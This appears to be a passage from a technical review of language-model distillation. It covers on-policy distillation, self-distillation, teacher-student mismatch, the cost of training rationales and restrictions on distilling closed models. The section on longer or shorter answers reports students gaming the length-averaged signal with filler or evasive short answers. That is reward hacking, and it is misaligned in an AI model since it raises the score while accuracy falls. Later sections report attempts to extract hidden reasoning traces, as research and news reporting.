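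*On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 report from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an example of which tokens are penalized. A 4-billion-parameter student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic, although the ice would melt. The 235-billion-parameter teacher gave low probabilities to the tokens that began each misguided phrase. The wrong final answer got no penalty because it followed predictably from the text before it. Reinforcement learning would have given every token in that solution the same penalty.

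Agarwal and colleagues proposed the method in 2023 as Generalized Knowledge Distillation. Their version could also mix in text from other sources. Thinking Machines also credits DAGGER, an imitation-learning algorithm from 2010 in which the expert labels the situations the learner reaches.

The student gets no score for tokens it never samples, which limits what a teacher can introduce. Armandpour and colleagues derive the size of the push on token j, where s_j is its signal and s̄ is the average signal under the student:

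$$\text{push}_j=\pi_\theta(j)\,(s_j-\bar{s})$$

For the same difference in signal, a token with a probability of 0.001 under the student gets a push 300 times weaker than one with a probability of 0.3. Fine-tuning the student on the teacher's text can raise the probability of any token, which is a reason to do it before on-policy distillation. Both of the best-known results from 2025 came from training in that order.

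### Results against fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

One of those results is in the Qwen3 technical report, whose figures Thinking Machines reproduce. The Qwen team first fine-tuned a student on teacher-written text and then continued in two ways (scores in percent):

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on teacher-written text | 55.0 | 55.6 | not reported |
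| Followed by reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| Followed by on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation gave a better result in a tenth of the time. Thinking Machines then repeated the experiment in a simpler form. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 examples generated by QwQ-32B, which brought its score on the 2024 AIME to 60%. On-policy distillation then raised the score to 70% in about 150 steps, using roughly 77,000 problems.

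They estimate that plain fine-tuning would have needed about 2 million examples to reach 70%. By that estimate, on-policy distillation took a ninth of the computation if the teacher's examples already existed, and a thirtieth if the developer had to generate them. Nobody ran the larger fine-tuning job, so the estimate extends a trend line from 400,000 examples to five times as many. If the trend flattened, the saving would be larger. There is stronger evidence for the other finding, that on-policy distillation added ten points with little computation to the score of a student that had already learned a lot from fixed text.

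On-policy distillation also outperformed reinforcement learning in two mathematics comparisons from 2026. In *When to Follow the Teacher*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B for the same number of steps with each method. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 14.7% to 23.3% with supervised fine-tuning, 22.3% with reinforcement learning, and about 32% with on-policy distillation from a 4-billion-parameter teacher. In *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the same student averaged 30.8% across eight mathematics tests with reinforcement learning and 39.4% with on-policy distillation. The gap was three points for a 0.6-billion-parameter student.

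The advantage did not extend to programming in Sabbaghi and colleagues' experiments. With an 8-billion-parameter teacher, the student scored between 68.3% and 71.3% on HumanEval, depending on the form of the divergence. The student scored 68.3% before training and 71.8% with reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek's students could solve new problems after training on R1's text, but on-policy distillation may not have the same effect. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem from Qwen3-1.7B-Base before and after training with several teachers. On-policy distillation clearly helped for up to about 64 attempts. Beyond that the untrained model caught up, much as base models caught up with versions trained by reinforcement learning. In this respect on-policy distillation seems closer to reinforcement learning than to imitation,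 which makes sense if the student can only learn from text it already writes.

In the same experiments, the student learned more from one attempt at each of many problems than from two or eight attempts at each of fewer problems, with the same amount of computation. Repeated attempts are less necessary when the teacher scores every token, because training no longer requires comparing a group of attempts to identify the good ones.

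### The student as its own teacher

The judge doesn't have to be a larger model. In privileged self-distillation, the student writes a solution from the problem alone. A frozen copy of the student then scores it with something extra in the prompt, such as a correct solution or an error message. If c is the extra information, the signal for each token is

$$\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,c,y_{<t})-\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

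The same parameters produce both terms, so any difference between them comes from c. STaR's rationalization also put the answer in the prompt, but it trained the student on text the hinted model wrote, so the student copied whatever reasoning the hint had prompted. Here the hinted copy only scores what the student wrote without the hint.

That doesn't remove the influence of the hint. The muffin student's solution adds the muffins sold, 12 + 4 = 16, and subtracts the total from 24. A copy that has seen the teacher's solution, which subtracts each sale in turn, will predict a minus sign after the 12. It will probably give the plus sign a low score, although the student's method is valid.

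Three papers from early 2026 established the approach. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao et al.) gave the copy a reference solution. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld et al.) gave it demonstrations, mainly to teach the model new tasks without making it forget old ones. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter et al.) gave it feedback such as the errors from a failed program. Armandpour and colleagues describe the gains in all three as strong.

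Later papers ran these methods again as baselines, with very uneven results. Besides Sabbaghi and colleagues, they include Ardywibowo, Dalal and Jiao (2026), in *A Good Self-Teacher Meets the Student Where They Are*; Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridged Self-Distillation for On-Policy Learning*; and Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures*. Scores are in percent:

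| Student and test | Extra information for the copy | Untrained | Reinforcement learning | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 (Sabbaghi and colleagues) | Reference solution | 27.5 | 30.6 | 41.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AIME 2024 (Sabbaghi and colleagues) | Reference solution | 14.7 | 22.3 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, MATH (Ardywibowo and colleagues) | Reference solution | not given | 68.4 | 61.2 |
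| Qwen3-4B, three contests (Chen and colleagues) | Larger model's trace | 59.2 | 60.6 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, programming (Yu and colleagues) | Test results and errors | 31.0 | 43.7 | 49.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 (Yu and colleagues) | Little beyond right or wrong | 16.9 | 17.1 | 7.3 |

All four papers propose rival methods, so their authors had little reason to tune the baseline carefully. Still, Sabbaghi and colleagues used the settings that reproduced Zhao and colleagues' best results, and Ardywibowo and colleagues tuned every method. The pattern is also plausible. Self-distillation worked for the 8-billion-parameter student, which could make good use of a solution in its prompt, and for programming, where error messages help locate the fault. In mathematics, a bare verdict of right or wrong gives the copy almost nothing to base its scores on.

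In March 2026, Jeonghye Kim and colleagues offered an explanation for the failures in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* As Armandpour and colleagues summarize it, the copy that has the solution doesn't express uncertainty, so training makes the student express less of it. This effect is stronger when the extra information is richer. It does the most damage on unfamiliar problems when the training covers a wide range of tasks.

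Chen and colleagues' baseline run looks like a case of this. Qwen3-4B peaked at 63.3% after 25 steps of self-distillation and fell to 55.8% by step 150, while its answers shrank from 16,800 tokens to 12,500. Earlier experiments found little harm in deleting words like "wait" from a teacher's traces, but those deletions left the checks that followed the words in place. A student that has learned not to write "wait" may never start the check.

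### Why a better solver can be a worse judge

A score for each token is useful only if the teacher favors the tokens that help the student. Armandpour and colleagues measured this in May 2026 without training anything. They sampled 200 answers to each question from a student, then tens of thousands more from the points where those answers diverged, to see which next tokens most often led the student to a right answer. They then compared the change to the student that would most raise its success rate with the change that a given teacher would produce. Their measure of agreement is 1 if the two changes match completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed.

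The tests were BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about short texts, and MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on academic subjects:

| Judge | 0.6B student, BoolQ | 0.6B student, MMLU | 1.7B student, BoolQ | 1.7B student, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own copy with a correct solution | 0.047 | 0.040 | 0.028 | 0.010 |
| Own copy with a summary of one | 0.041 | 0.047 | 0.050 | 0.036 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.018 | 0.000 | 0.040 | 0.017 |
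| Qwen3-8B | 0.018 | 0.011 | 0.053 | 0.014 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.036 | 0.017 |

A copy of the smaller student was a better judge for it than any larger model. For the student with 1.7 billion parameters, Qwen3-8B was the best judge on BoolQ, and a copy of the student with a summarized solution was best on MMLU. Armandpour and colleagues suggest that a very small model can't use the preferences of a much larger one. These differences are uncertain because most of the margins of error are 0.02 to 0.04 and overlap.

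Two other findings from the experiment seem more reliable. First, all the scores are close to zero, so most of what a teacher objects to has little to do with getting the answer right. For example, a teacher may prefer "therefore" to "so". Second, the feedback was better on the student's failed attempts than on its successful ones (0.058 against 0.001 for the larger student on BoolQ), since a successful attempt leaves a teacher less to fix.

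In a cruder test, Sabbaghi and colleagues took 512 solutions by Qwen3-1.7B, replaced one token in each with the 4-billion-parameter teacher's first choice, and let the student finish. Replacing the token where the two models disagreed most turned a wrong answer right in 9.6% of cases and a right answer wrong in 9.8%. Some answers would flip after any change, and the experiment did not control for that. But if the teacher's choices generally helped the student, the two figures should not have been so close.

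The best method for the teacher may not be the best one for the student. Suppose the student succeeds 50% of the time when it lists cases and 20% of the time when it uses algebra, and it uses algebra in one attempt out of ten. Its overall success rate is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 47%. The teacher is excellent at algebra and always uses it. If training makes the student use algebra half the time without improving its algebra, its success rate drops to 35%. Sabbaghi and colleagues prove that a small step towards a stronger teacher can lower the student's success rate in this way, even when the training also rewards right answers.

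Teachers are also worse at finishing a student's attempt than at solving a problem from the start. Ma and colleagues found that a 4-billion-parameter teacher scored 57.8% when it started from scratch and 53.7% when it continued from the middle of a student's attempt. Reinforcement learning on whole problems raised its score from scratch to 61.6%, but its score from the middle only to 54.2%. It was also no better as a teacher after this training, since students averaged 39.4% after on-policy distillation from it and 40.0% after distillation from the original.

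Wang and colleagues had found a similar mismatch in July. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with two teachers that had been through reinforcement learning. The 1.7-billion-parameter teacher averaged 50.2% on seven mathematics tests, and the 4-billion-parameter one averaged 65.4%. The weaker teacher produced a slightly better student, which averaged 28.1% against 26.7%. Wang and colleagues describe the stronger teacher's student as nearly stagnant, but its final scores were not far behind (9.4% against 10.6% on the 2025 AIME).

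To explain the difference, they compared the average signal per token on the student's right and wrong attempts. A useful teacher should give the right attempts a higher signal. The larger teacher gave the wrong attempts a higher signal throughout training, while the smaller one did so only at first. With a stronger student, the fully trained version of Qwen3-1.7B, the larger teacher gave better results on the AIME, so the problem was the distance between teacher and student rather than the teacher's strength.

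### Higher scores from longer or shorter answers

Thinking Machines call the reverse divergence "unhackable" because a student can only lower it by writing text to which the teacher assigns high probability. Wang and colleagues show that this can fail in practice, since training programs often average the signal over the length of the answer.

Suppose the signals for a wrong solution of 100 tokens add up to −50, for an average of −0.5. If the student adds 900 tokens of filler that it and the teacher rate equally, the sum stays the same but the average rises to −0.05, which removes most of the penalty. A student can also write a short answer that restates the problem in words the teacher rates highly and stops before any step that might count against it.

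In some training runs the answers grew until they hit the length limit, and in another they shrank to a few safe words. In all of these runs, the average signal kept rising while accuracy fell.

The signal's lopsided range makes this worse. A token with a probability of 0.6 under the student can earn at most ln(1/0.6) = 0.51, but if the teacher gives it one chance in a million, it costs 13.3. A few tokens can dominate an update. Wang and colleagues therefore tried cutting off signals beyond a fixed limit, and also compressing them:

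$$\tilde{s}=\operatorname{sign}(s)\,\ln(1+|s|)$$

Compression turns −13.3 into −2.66 and −1.79 into −1.03. With the smaller teacher, it raised the student's average from 28.1% to 30.4%. With the larger teacher, it had almost no effect, but cutting off the extremes raised the average from 26.7% to 28.1%. Wang and colleagues think a distant teacher's extreme signals are mostly noise, so removing them is better than shrinking them.

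### Following the teacher only where it helps

Papers from October 2026 address the mismatch itself. Sabbaghi and colleagues weight each of the teacher's preferences by its advantage for the student, meaning how much the token changes the student's own chance of finishing correctly:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t}\sum_{a}\pi_T(a\mid h_t)\,A(h_t,a)\,\log\pi_\theta(a\mid h_t)\right]$$

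Here h_t is the problem and the student's text so far, a is a possible next token, A is its advantage, and H is the length of the solution. If the student's success rate is 40% at some point and a token would raise it to 70%, the token's advantage is 0.3. A token that the teacher rates highly but that would lower the student's success rate has a negative advantage, so training makes it less likely.

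Measuring the advantage of every token would take a huge number of new attempts. Sabbaghi and colleagues prove that the final results of the student's ordinary attempts are enough to estimate the whole objective. Training makes the student's tokens more likely after a success, especially those the teacher also favored. After a failure, it makes the student's tokens less likely and the teacher's alternatives more likely.

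They tried this with an outside teacher and with a copy of the student that had the solution. The first column gives scores on held-out problems from the training collection, and AMC and HMMT are two other contests (percent):

| Training of Qwen3-1.7B | OpenThoughts | AIME 2024 | AMC | HMMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6 | 14.7 | 40.1 | 5.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 71.8 | 22.3 | 51.4 | 10.6 |
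| 4B teacher, unweighted | 73.2 | 32.1 | 61.8 | 16.0 |
| 4B teacher, weighted | 78.4 | 35.0 | 65.1 | 15.8 |
| Own copy, unweighted | 55.2 | 15.6 | 45.7 | 6.4 |
| Own copy, weighted | 70.2 | 35.0 | 61.4 | 14.2 |

With an outside teacher, weighting added a few points on three of the tests. With a copy of the student as the teacher, the student made no real progress without weighting, but with it did almost as well as with the outside teacher. The weighted method has the advantage of also using the final result of each attempt, which the plain methods don't. That can't fully explain the improvement, because a method that simply added a reward to on-policy distillation reached only 25.0% on the AIME.

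However, a teacher had probably written what the student's copy was given in its prompt, because the solutions in the OpenThoughts collection came from stronger models. Weighting also failed once, on a biology test of only 50 questions, where Qwen3-4B-Instruct's score fell from 36% to 32%.

### Training the teacher to teach

Ardywibowo and colleagues ask what the ideal judge would look like. They show that its scores would improve the student exactly as reinforcement learning does if it gave each token the probability

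$$\pi_T^{*}(a)\;\propto\;\pi_\theta(a)\,e^{A(a)/\beta}$$

The ideal judge's distribution is the student's own, shifted towards tokens that help the student succeed. A larger β makes the shift smaller. Suppose the student gives a plus sign probability 0.6 and a minus sign 0.4, then succeeds 20% of the time after the plus and 70% after the minus. Its overall success rate is 40%, so the advantages are −0.2 and +0.3. With β = 0.5, the ideal judge gives the plus sign 0.36 and the minus sign 0.64. A copy of the student that had seen the solution might give the minus sign 0.99, a much larger correction than the student's success rates justify.

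JOLT trains both the student and a copy of the student that has extra information. The copy is rewarded for solving the problem and penalized for moving away from the student's probabilities. On MATH, this brought Qwen3-0.6B to 72.1% accuracy, compared with 61.2% when the copy was not trained and 68.4% with reinforcement learning. JOLT matched reinforcement learning's accuracy with a thirteenth of the generated text. Its lead in final accuracy is less certain, because the reinforcement-learning runs varied by nearly four points.

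On longer tasks, the copy's scores alone were not enough. In AppWorld, where a model operates simulated apps, the student passed 51.9% of the checks with JOLT and 62.2% with reinforcement learning. When JOLT was combined with rewards for the student's own attempts, it passed 72.1%. The untrained copy did much worse, at 29.5%.

Ma and colleagues instead trained an outside teacher by cutting off the student's attempts partway and rewarding the teacher for completing them correctly. Its accuracy at completing partial attempts rose to 56.7%, compared with 54.2% for the teacher trained on whole problems, but it was slightly worse at solving problems from the start.

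They also let the teacher write. Whenever the teacher's most likely next token was a word like "wait" and none of the student's five most likely tokens was, the teacher took over for a short passage and then handed back. The student's averages on eight mathematics tests, in percent, were:

| Teacher | Scores only | Scores and short passages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.0 | 45.3 |
| Trained on whole problems | 39.4 | 45.4 |
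| Trained on the student's attempts | 41.3 | 47.7 |

The paper's main result is a gain of 8.3 points over standard on-policy distillation. About six of those points come from the passages the teacher writes, and about two from special training for the teacher. Once a student has gone wrong, it learns little from scores on the rest of a failing attempt, but a passage that changes course can put it in a position it would never have reached.

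### Teachers that supply only text

On-policy distillation normally requires the teacher's token probabilities and a teacher that divides text into the same tokens as the student, but companies often sell access only to a model's text output. Chen and colleagues avoid both requirements with Bridged Self-Distillation, which puts the teacher's solution in the prompt of a copy of the student and has that copy score the student's attempts.

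The copy's scores don't decide whether a solution was good. An automatic check does that, as in reinforcement learning, and successful attempts get the usual treatment. On failed attempts, the copy's signal δ for each token adjusts the size of the penalty by the factor

$$w=(1-\lambda)+\lambda\,\text{clip}\big(e^{-\delta}\big)$$

where λ sets the strength of the adjustment and "clip" keeps it within fixed limits. With λ at 1 and no limits, a token with a signal of −1.79 would get six times the usual penalty. One that the copy likes better than the student did gets a smaller penalty.

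Chen and colleagues tested Bridged Self-Distillation with three teachers and four small Qwen3 students on 90 contest problems. It improved every student, by 1.2 to 4.7 points, and did at least as well as the alternatives in 11 of the 12 teacher-student pairings. Its biggest advantage over fine-tuning came with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which returned answers of about 247 tokens without its full reasoning. Students fine-tuned on these answers learned to write short ones, and the smallest student's score fell from 10.8% to 2.8%. With Bridged Self-Distillation, it rose to 12.5%.

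They also varied what the copy had in its prompt, using Qwen3-4B as the student and Qwen3-32B as the teacher:

| Training | Average, percent |
|---|---|
| None | 59.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, no copy | 60.6 |
| Copy with the answer only | 61.7 |
| Copy with a short hint and the answer | 61.7 |
| Copy with an outline and the answer | 62.5 |
| Copy with the teacher's full trace | 63.9 |
| Full trace, adjusting successful attempts too | 61.4 |

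The teacher's trace led to a score about two points higher than the bare answer did. This modest gain equals two of the 90 problems and is based on four attempts at each. The last row is consistent with Armandpour and colleagues' finding that feedback helps mainly on failed attempts.

### An outside judge against the student's own copy

Yu and colleagues come closest to a fair comparison between the two kinds of judge. For each problem, their student makes several attempts, and the judge gets two that succeeded and one that failed before it scores another. This extra information comes entirely from the student. They used it with a teacher of 14 billion parameters and with a copy of the 4-billion-parameter student (percent correct):

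| Training of Qwen3-4B | Tool use | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | 28.8 |
| Fine-tuning on the 14B teacher's solutions | 55.9 | 46.1 |
| 14B teacher as judge, without the attempts | 59.6 | 60.9 |
| Own copy as judge, Hübotter and colleagues' method | 62.0 | 48.8 |
| Own copy as judge, with the attempts | 64.6 | 57.0 |
| 14B teacher as judge, with the attempts | 66.4 | 61.9 |

Given the same information, the larger model was the better judge by 1.8 points on tool use and 4.9 on programming. Giving the judge the attempts to compare helped more than using the larger model in three of the four cases, so the judge's information mattered at least as much as its size. In every case, the student learned more from scores on its own attempts than from copying the teacher's solutions.

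It also overtook the teacher, which scored only 56.0% and 46.8%. The programming result needs some caution. According to Ardywibowo and colleagues, the protocol that Hübotter and colleagues introduced for this benchmark trains the student on the same 131 problems that appear in the test, and only some of the test cases are new. If Yu and colleagues followed it, their student had practised on these problems and the teacher had not. In that case, tool use is the better guide, and there a student with no outside teacher came within two points of one judged by a model more than three times its size.

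## What each source costs and who may use it

Whether an outside source is worth using depends on its price and its effect on scores. Some of the strongest models are also not allowed as teachers, or show only part of their reasoning.

### The price of a kept rationale

Developers pay for every attempt but keep only the ones that pass the filter. If an attempt costs c and a share p of attempts pass, each kept rationale takes 1/p attempts on average, so

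$$\text{price of a kept rationale}=\frac{c}{p}$$

The cost of an attempt, c, is the number of tokens times the price per token for a model, and the hours spent times hourly pay for a person.

The example below uses August 2024 prices from Bansal and colleagues. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, at $10.50 per million output tokens, represents a strong teacher, and Gemini 1.5 Flash, at $0.30, represents a small student. These prices are out of date, but the same formula works with newer ones. Each model attempt is 500 tokens long. The 61% is the share of MATH problems that Gemini 1.5 Pro solved in one attempt. The other pass rates are assumptions, and so are the expert's fee of $60 an hour and the time the expert needs, which is half an hour for an ordinary problem and three hours for a hard one.

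| Source | Problem | Cost of one attempt | Share that passes | Price of a kept rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Ordinary | $30 | 95% | $31.58 |
| Strong teacher | Ordinary | $0.00525 | 61% | $0.0086 |
| Small student | Ordinary | $0.00015 | 50% | $0.0003 |
| Expert | Hard | $180 | 80% | $225 |
| Strong teacher | Hard | $0.00525 | 10% | $0.0525 |
| Small student | Hard | $0.00015 | 0.01% | $1.50 |

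The student's rationale costs about 1/29 as much as the teacher's on the ordinary problem, but about 29 times as much on the hard one. A teacher attempt costs 35 times as much as a student attempt, so the student is cheaper only when its success rate is more than 1/35 of the teacher's. If the teacher solves a problem 10% of the time, the student must solve it more than about 0.3% of the time to be cheaper.

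Both models remain far cheaper than the expert, so price is rarely a reason to hire one. Even if the teacher wrote 10,000 tokens per attempt, as reasoning models often do, a rationale for the hard problem would cost $1.05. The student's success rate would have to fall to about one in 1.5 million before its rationale cost as much as the expert's. Long before that, most of its correct answers would probably be lucky guesses, since a blind guess on the AIME has a one in a thousand chance of being right.

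Using an average pass rate can also underestimate the attempts needed to cover every problem. Suppose a student solves half of the training problems 90% of the time and the other half 1% of the time. Its average pass rate is 45.5%, which implies 2.2 attempts per kept rationale, but nearly all of those rationales will be for the easy half. Getting one rationale for every problem takes about 1.1 attempts on each easy problem and 100 on each hard one, an average of 51 per problem.

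### How much time an expert needs

The 50 solutions that Du and colleagues tested came from volunteers, so they have no market price, but their length gives a lower limit on the time they took. The first versions averaged 2,679 tokens, or roughly 2,000 words. At 40 words a minute, typing one would take 50 minutes, and typing all 50 about 42 hours. At the assumed $60 an hour, the typing alone would cost about $2,500, excluding the time spent solving the problems and on the three rounds of revision.

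Checking adds to the cost. Paying a second person to solve every problem was affordable for GSM8K, which consists of school arithmetic, but on an olympiad problem the second solver may need as long as the first.

A short reference solution takes much less writing than a long rationale. The human solutions to the MATH algebra problems averaged about 162 tokens, which takes about three minutes to type, so the expert spends nearly all of the time on the mathematics. This is another reason to ask experts for short references and let a model write the long version. Solutions already published online cost even less.

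### A weaker model on the same budget

Comparing two models fairly on cost means giving the cheaper one more attempts. The computation for one token is about twice the model's number of parameters, so if both models write solutions of the same length, Bansal and colleagues get equal budgets when

$$S_{\text{weak}}=\frac{P_{\text{strong}}}{P_{\text{weak}}}\,S_{\text{strong}}$$

where S is the number of solutions sampled per problem and P the number of parameters. For Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B, they used a small budget of three attempts against one and a large budget of 30 against ten. The weaker model's data compared with the stronger model's as follows:

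| Measure | MATH, small budget | MATH, large budget | GSM8K, small budget | GSM8K, large budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | +11% | +6% | +8% | +1% |
| Distinct correct solutions per problem | +86% | +125% | +134% | +158% |

The weaker model's rate of false positives was 7% higher on MATH and 2% higher on GSM8K. These figures come from reading 50 solutions by each model, so they depend on only a few cases, but Gemini 1.5 Pro's ratings of 500 solutions showed a similar pattern.

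Bansal and colleagues then fine-tuned three students on each dataset. Gemma-7B learned from two outside teachers. Gemma2-9B learned either from itself or from the larger model, and Gemma2-27B either from itself or from the smaller one. The table gives the relative improvement from using the weaker model's data:

| Student | MATH, small budget | MATH, large budget | GSM8K, small budget | GSM8K, large budget |
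|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6% | 5.8% | 4.2% | 1.3% |
| Gemma2-9B | 3.8% | 2% | 1.5% | about 0 |
| Gemma2-27B | 5.8% | 4.3% | 1.2% | 1.5% |

Training on the weaker model's data never gave worse results, but the gains are modest. A relative gain of 6% raises a score from 40% to 42.4%. The students trained on this data were no more likely to reach right answers through bad reasoning, even though the data contained more false positives.

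The last row is the most surprising, because Gemma2-27B learned more from a model a third of its size than from itself. The reason seems to be that the smaller model supplied more solutions. When Bansal and colleagues took one solution per problem from each model, students trained on the smaller model's data did worse than those trained on the larger model's. They also had the smaller model attempt each problem 30 times and kept only one correct solution per problem. Students trained on this data did better than those trained on data from a single attempt, but worse than those trained on all the correct solutions. So it helped both to solve more problems and to have more solutions to each.

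The advantage was larger with commercial models because their prices differed more. For the price of one solution by Gemini 1.5 Pro, a developer could buy 35 by Gemini 1.5 Flash, which raised coverage of MATH from 61.1% to 81%. The three students improved by a relative 31.6%, 14.4% and 10.9%. Five solutions from Flash cost about a seventh as much as one from Pro and still gave 69% coverage and gains of 19.1%, 9.8% and 5.7%. One Pro solution per problem is a very small budget, however, and the difference might be much smaller for a developer who could afford ten.

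The result was less consistent in two other settings. On programming problems with the large budget, the two Gemma2 models had similar coverage. The stronger model's data was better for Gemma-7B, but the weaker model's data was better for Gemma2-9B.

Without an answer key, the stronger Gemma2 model's solutions were slightly better training data than the weaker model's. This was true both with no filter, when over 65% of the Gemma2 solutions had wrong answers, and when a language model judged the solutions, which cut that share to about 25%. Flash still beat Pro without a key. But with no filter at all, two of the three students did better when trained on five Flash solutions per problem than on 35, so extra solutions from a cheaper model may not help unless the developer can discard the bad ones.

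### Cheap teachers since 2025

Later experiments also support using cheaper teachers, but for a different reason. In the comparison of 11 teachers described earlier, which used one set of traces from each, a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model taught Qwen2.5-7B better than DeepSeek-R1 did. The smaller teacher had no extra attempts to make up for lower quality, so its text must have suited the student better.

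Javaheri and colleagues found something similar with teachers that write short solutions. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 80.4% on three mathematics tests when taught by a version of itself trained by reinforcement learning, and 80.1% when taught by a 14-billion-parameter model. Bansal and colleagues got their result from extra samples, but extra samples didn't help here. A 0.5-billion-parameter student scored 47.4% on GSM8K with one teacher solution per question, 46.4% with three and 46.0% with eight.

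Giving the teacher eight attempts and keeping one correct solution raised the average scores of the 0.5-billion and 7-billion students by less than a point. The 1.5-billion student averaged 42.9%, far below the 61.1% it had reached with unfiltered solutions, and the paper doesn't explain why. The extra attempts may have added so little because the teachers already solved most of the questions on the first try, leaving few others for which they could add a correct solution.

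The same experiments also used two reasoning models as teachers, and their students scored lower than the ordinary model's student. Qwen3-14B's student averaged only 54.4%. This is weak evidence about reasoning models, because the tests cut off every answer at 2,048 tokens, and a student trained to write long traces may not have finished by then.

The assumption that both models write solutions of equal length also fails for long traces. A model with a third of the parameters is no cheaper per attempt if it writes three times as much, so the cost of a whole attempt is a better basis for comparison than the price per token.

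In some specialized tasks, a student may not need a teacher. Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) report in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* that a model trained on its own outputs scored the same on financial reasoning as one trained on the outputs of a more advanced Chinese model. They work for CTGT, which develops finance models. The company says its version of gpt-oss-120b scored 83.6% on a test of financial reasoning, slightly above the Chinese model Kimi K3 at 81.9%, and cost 1/160 as much per query. By the formula above, Kimi K3 would not be worth its price for such problems, though it might be for problems that the cheaper model never solves.

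### Who may train on a model's output

A developer that can afford a teacher model may still not be allowed to use it. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, covers distillation that the teacher's developer has not authorized. The Forum says this often breaks the terms of use or the licence that govern training on a model's outputs. Its main safety concern is that the student may acquire the teacher's abilities without the teacher's safeguards.

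Distillation is often authorized. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, cites Black Forest Labs, which distilled its best image generator into smaller versions. CNAS adds that some companies, including OpenAI, sell tools that let business customers train custom versions of their models. So a company can usually distill its own models, and a customer can distill a provider's models within the limits the provider sets. A developer who wants to build a rival reasoning model from a closed model's rationales is much less likely to have permission.

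Enforcement became stricter in 2026. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic had pressed the US government to act against distillation by Chinese companies, and officials had threatened sanctions, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026). In September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an operation, first observed in early July, to obtain what the company calls protected reasoning. This is the model's internal record of working through a task, which users don't see.

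The other main restriction is that providers hide the model's reasoning. Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* that providers of models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini typically show only the final response or a brief summary of the reasoning. Hiding the reasoning also raises the price of training text, because customers still pay for the hidden tokens. If a model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer, the developer pays for 10,500 tokens but receives only the answer and perhaps a summary.

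O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, raises another objection to hiding the reasoning. Users who run long automated tasks need to see it because it often gives the first sign that a model has gone off course. The providers' restriction therefore affects honest customers as well as rivals.

### Exact traces, summaries and final answers

How much a developer loses by having only a summary is disputed. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* argued for protecting exact reasoning traces, especially in cybersecurity. OpenAI had trained student models on coding and defensive security tasks, using either exact traces or high-level summaries. O'Shei reports that the students given exact traces did better after fine-tuning and a light round of reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning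 from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra.

Javaheri and colleagues had reached a different conclusion in September. They compared full traces with approximate ones based on what providers show, using a 3-billion-parameter Llama student. The approximate traces gave worse results right after fine-tuning, but after reinforcement learning the two kinds gave about the same results on the harder mathematics tests. This held for an open teacher and for two closed ones, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. On the easier GSM8K, students trained on approximate traces sometimes did worse.

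With the open teacher, reinforcement learning alone brought the student to 17.3% on Minerva and 14.8% on MATH-500. Fine-tuning on full traces before reinforcement learning raised those scores to 23.6% and 19.4%. The teacher's text added only about five or six points on each benchmark, which left little room for a difference to appear. A second round of training on harder problems did open a small gap in favor of full traces.

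Both findings may be right. On the mathematics problems, half of Claude Sonnet 4.6's traces were about 175 tokens or shorter, and a summary of a text that short can keep most of its content. A coding or security task can involve many steps and failed attempts, and a high-level summary will leave out most of them. OpenAI also used little reinforcement learning, which gave its students less opportunity to catch up. But OpenAI has a commercial interest in concluding that exact traces need protection, and Javaheri and colleagues tested only small students on mathematics.

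Javaheri and colleagues also studied a defense in which the provider alters the teacher's text to make it worse for training. With a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen student, a moderate level of alteration lowered the average score after fine-tuning from 38.0% to 30.7%. After reinforcement learning, the student scored 41.3% if it had trained on altered text, 40.6% if it had trained on normal text, and 40.3% if it had no teacher. They present this as reinforcement learning undoing the damage, but the normal text had added only 0.3 points for the alteration to remove.

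A Llama student, which did benefit from the teacher, gave the opposite result. After reinforcement learning, it scored 27.9% if it had first trained on normal text, 22.3% if on slightly altered text, and 24.3% if on neither. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't always make up for poor rationales. But the defense also makes the teacher worse, since even the slight alteration reduced its accuracy by a tenth.

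Some developers have only the teacher model's final responses, not its reasoning. Fine-tuning on these responses directly can harm the student, as Chen and colleagues found with GPT-5.6 Luna's short answers. Shen and colleagues found that, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the teacher, a 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 8.9 points higher on GSM8K and 6.4 points higher on MATH-500 when trained on approximate reasoning inferred from the responses than when trained on the responses directly.

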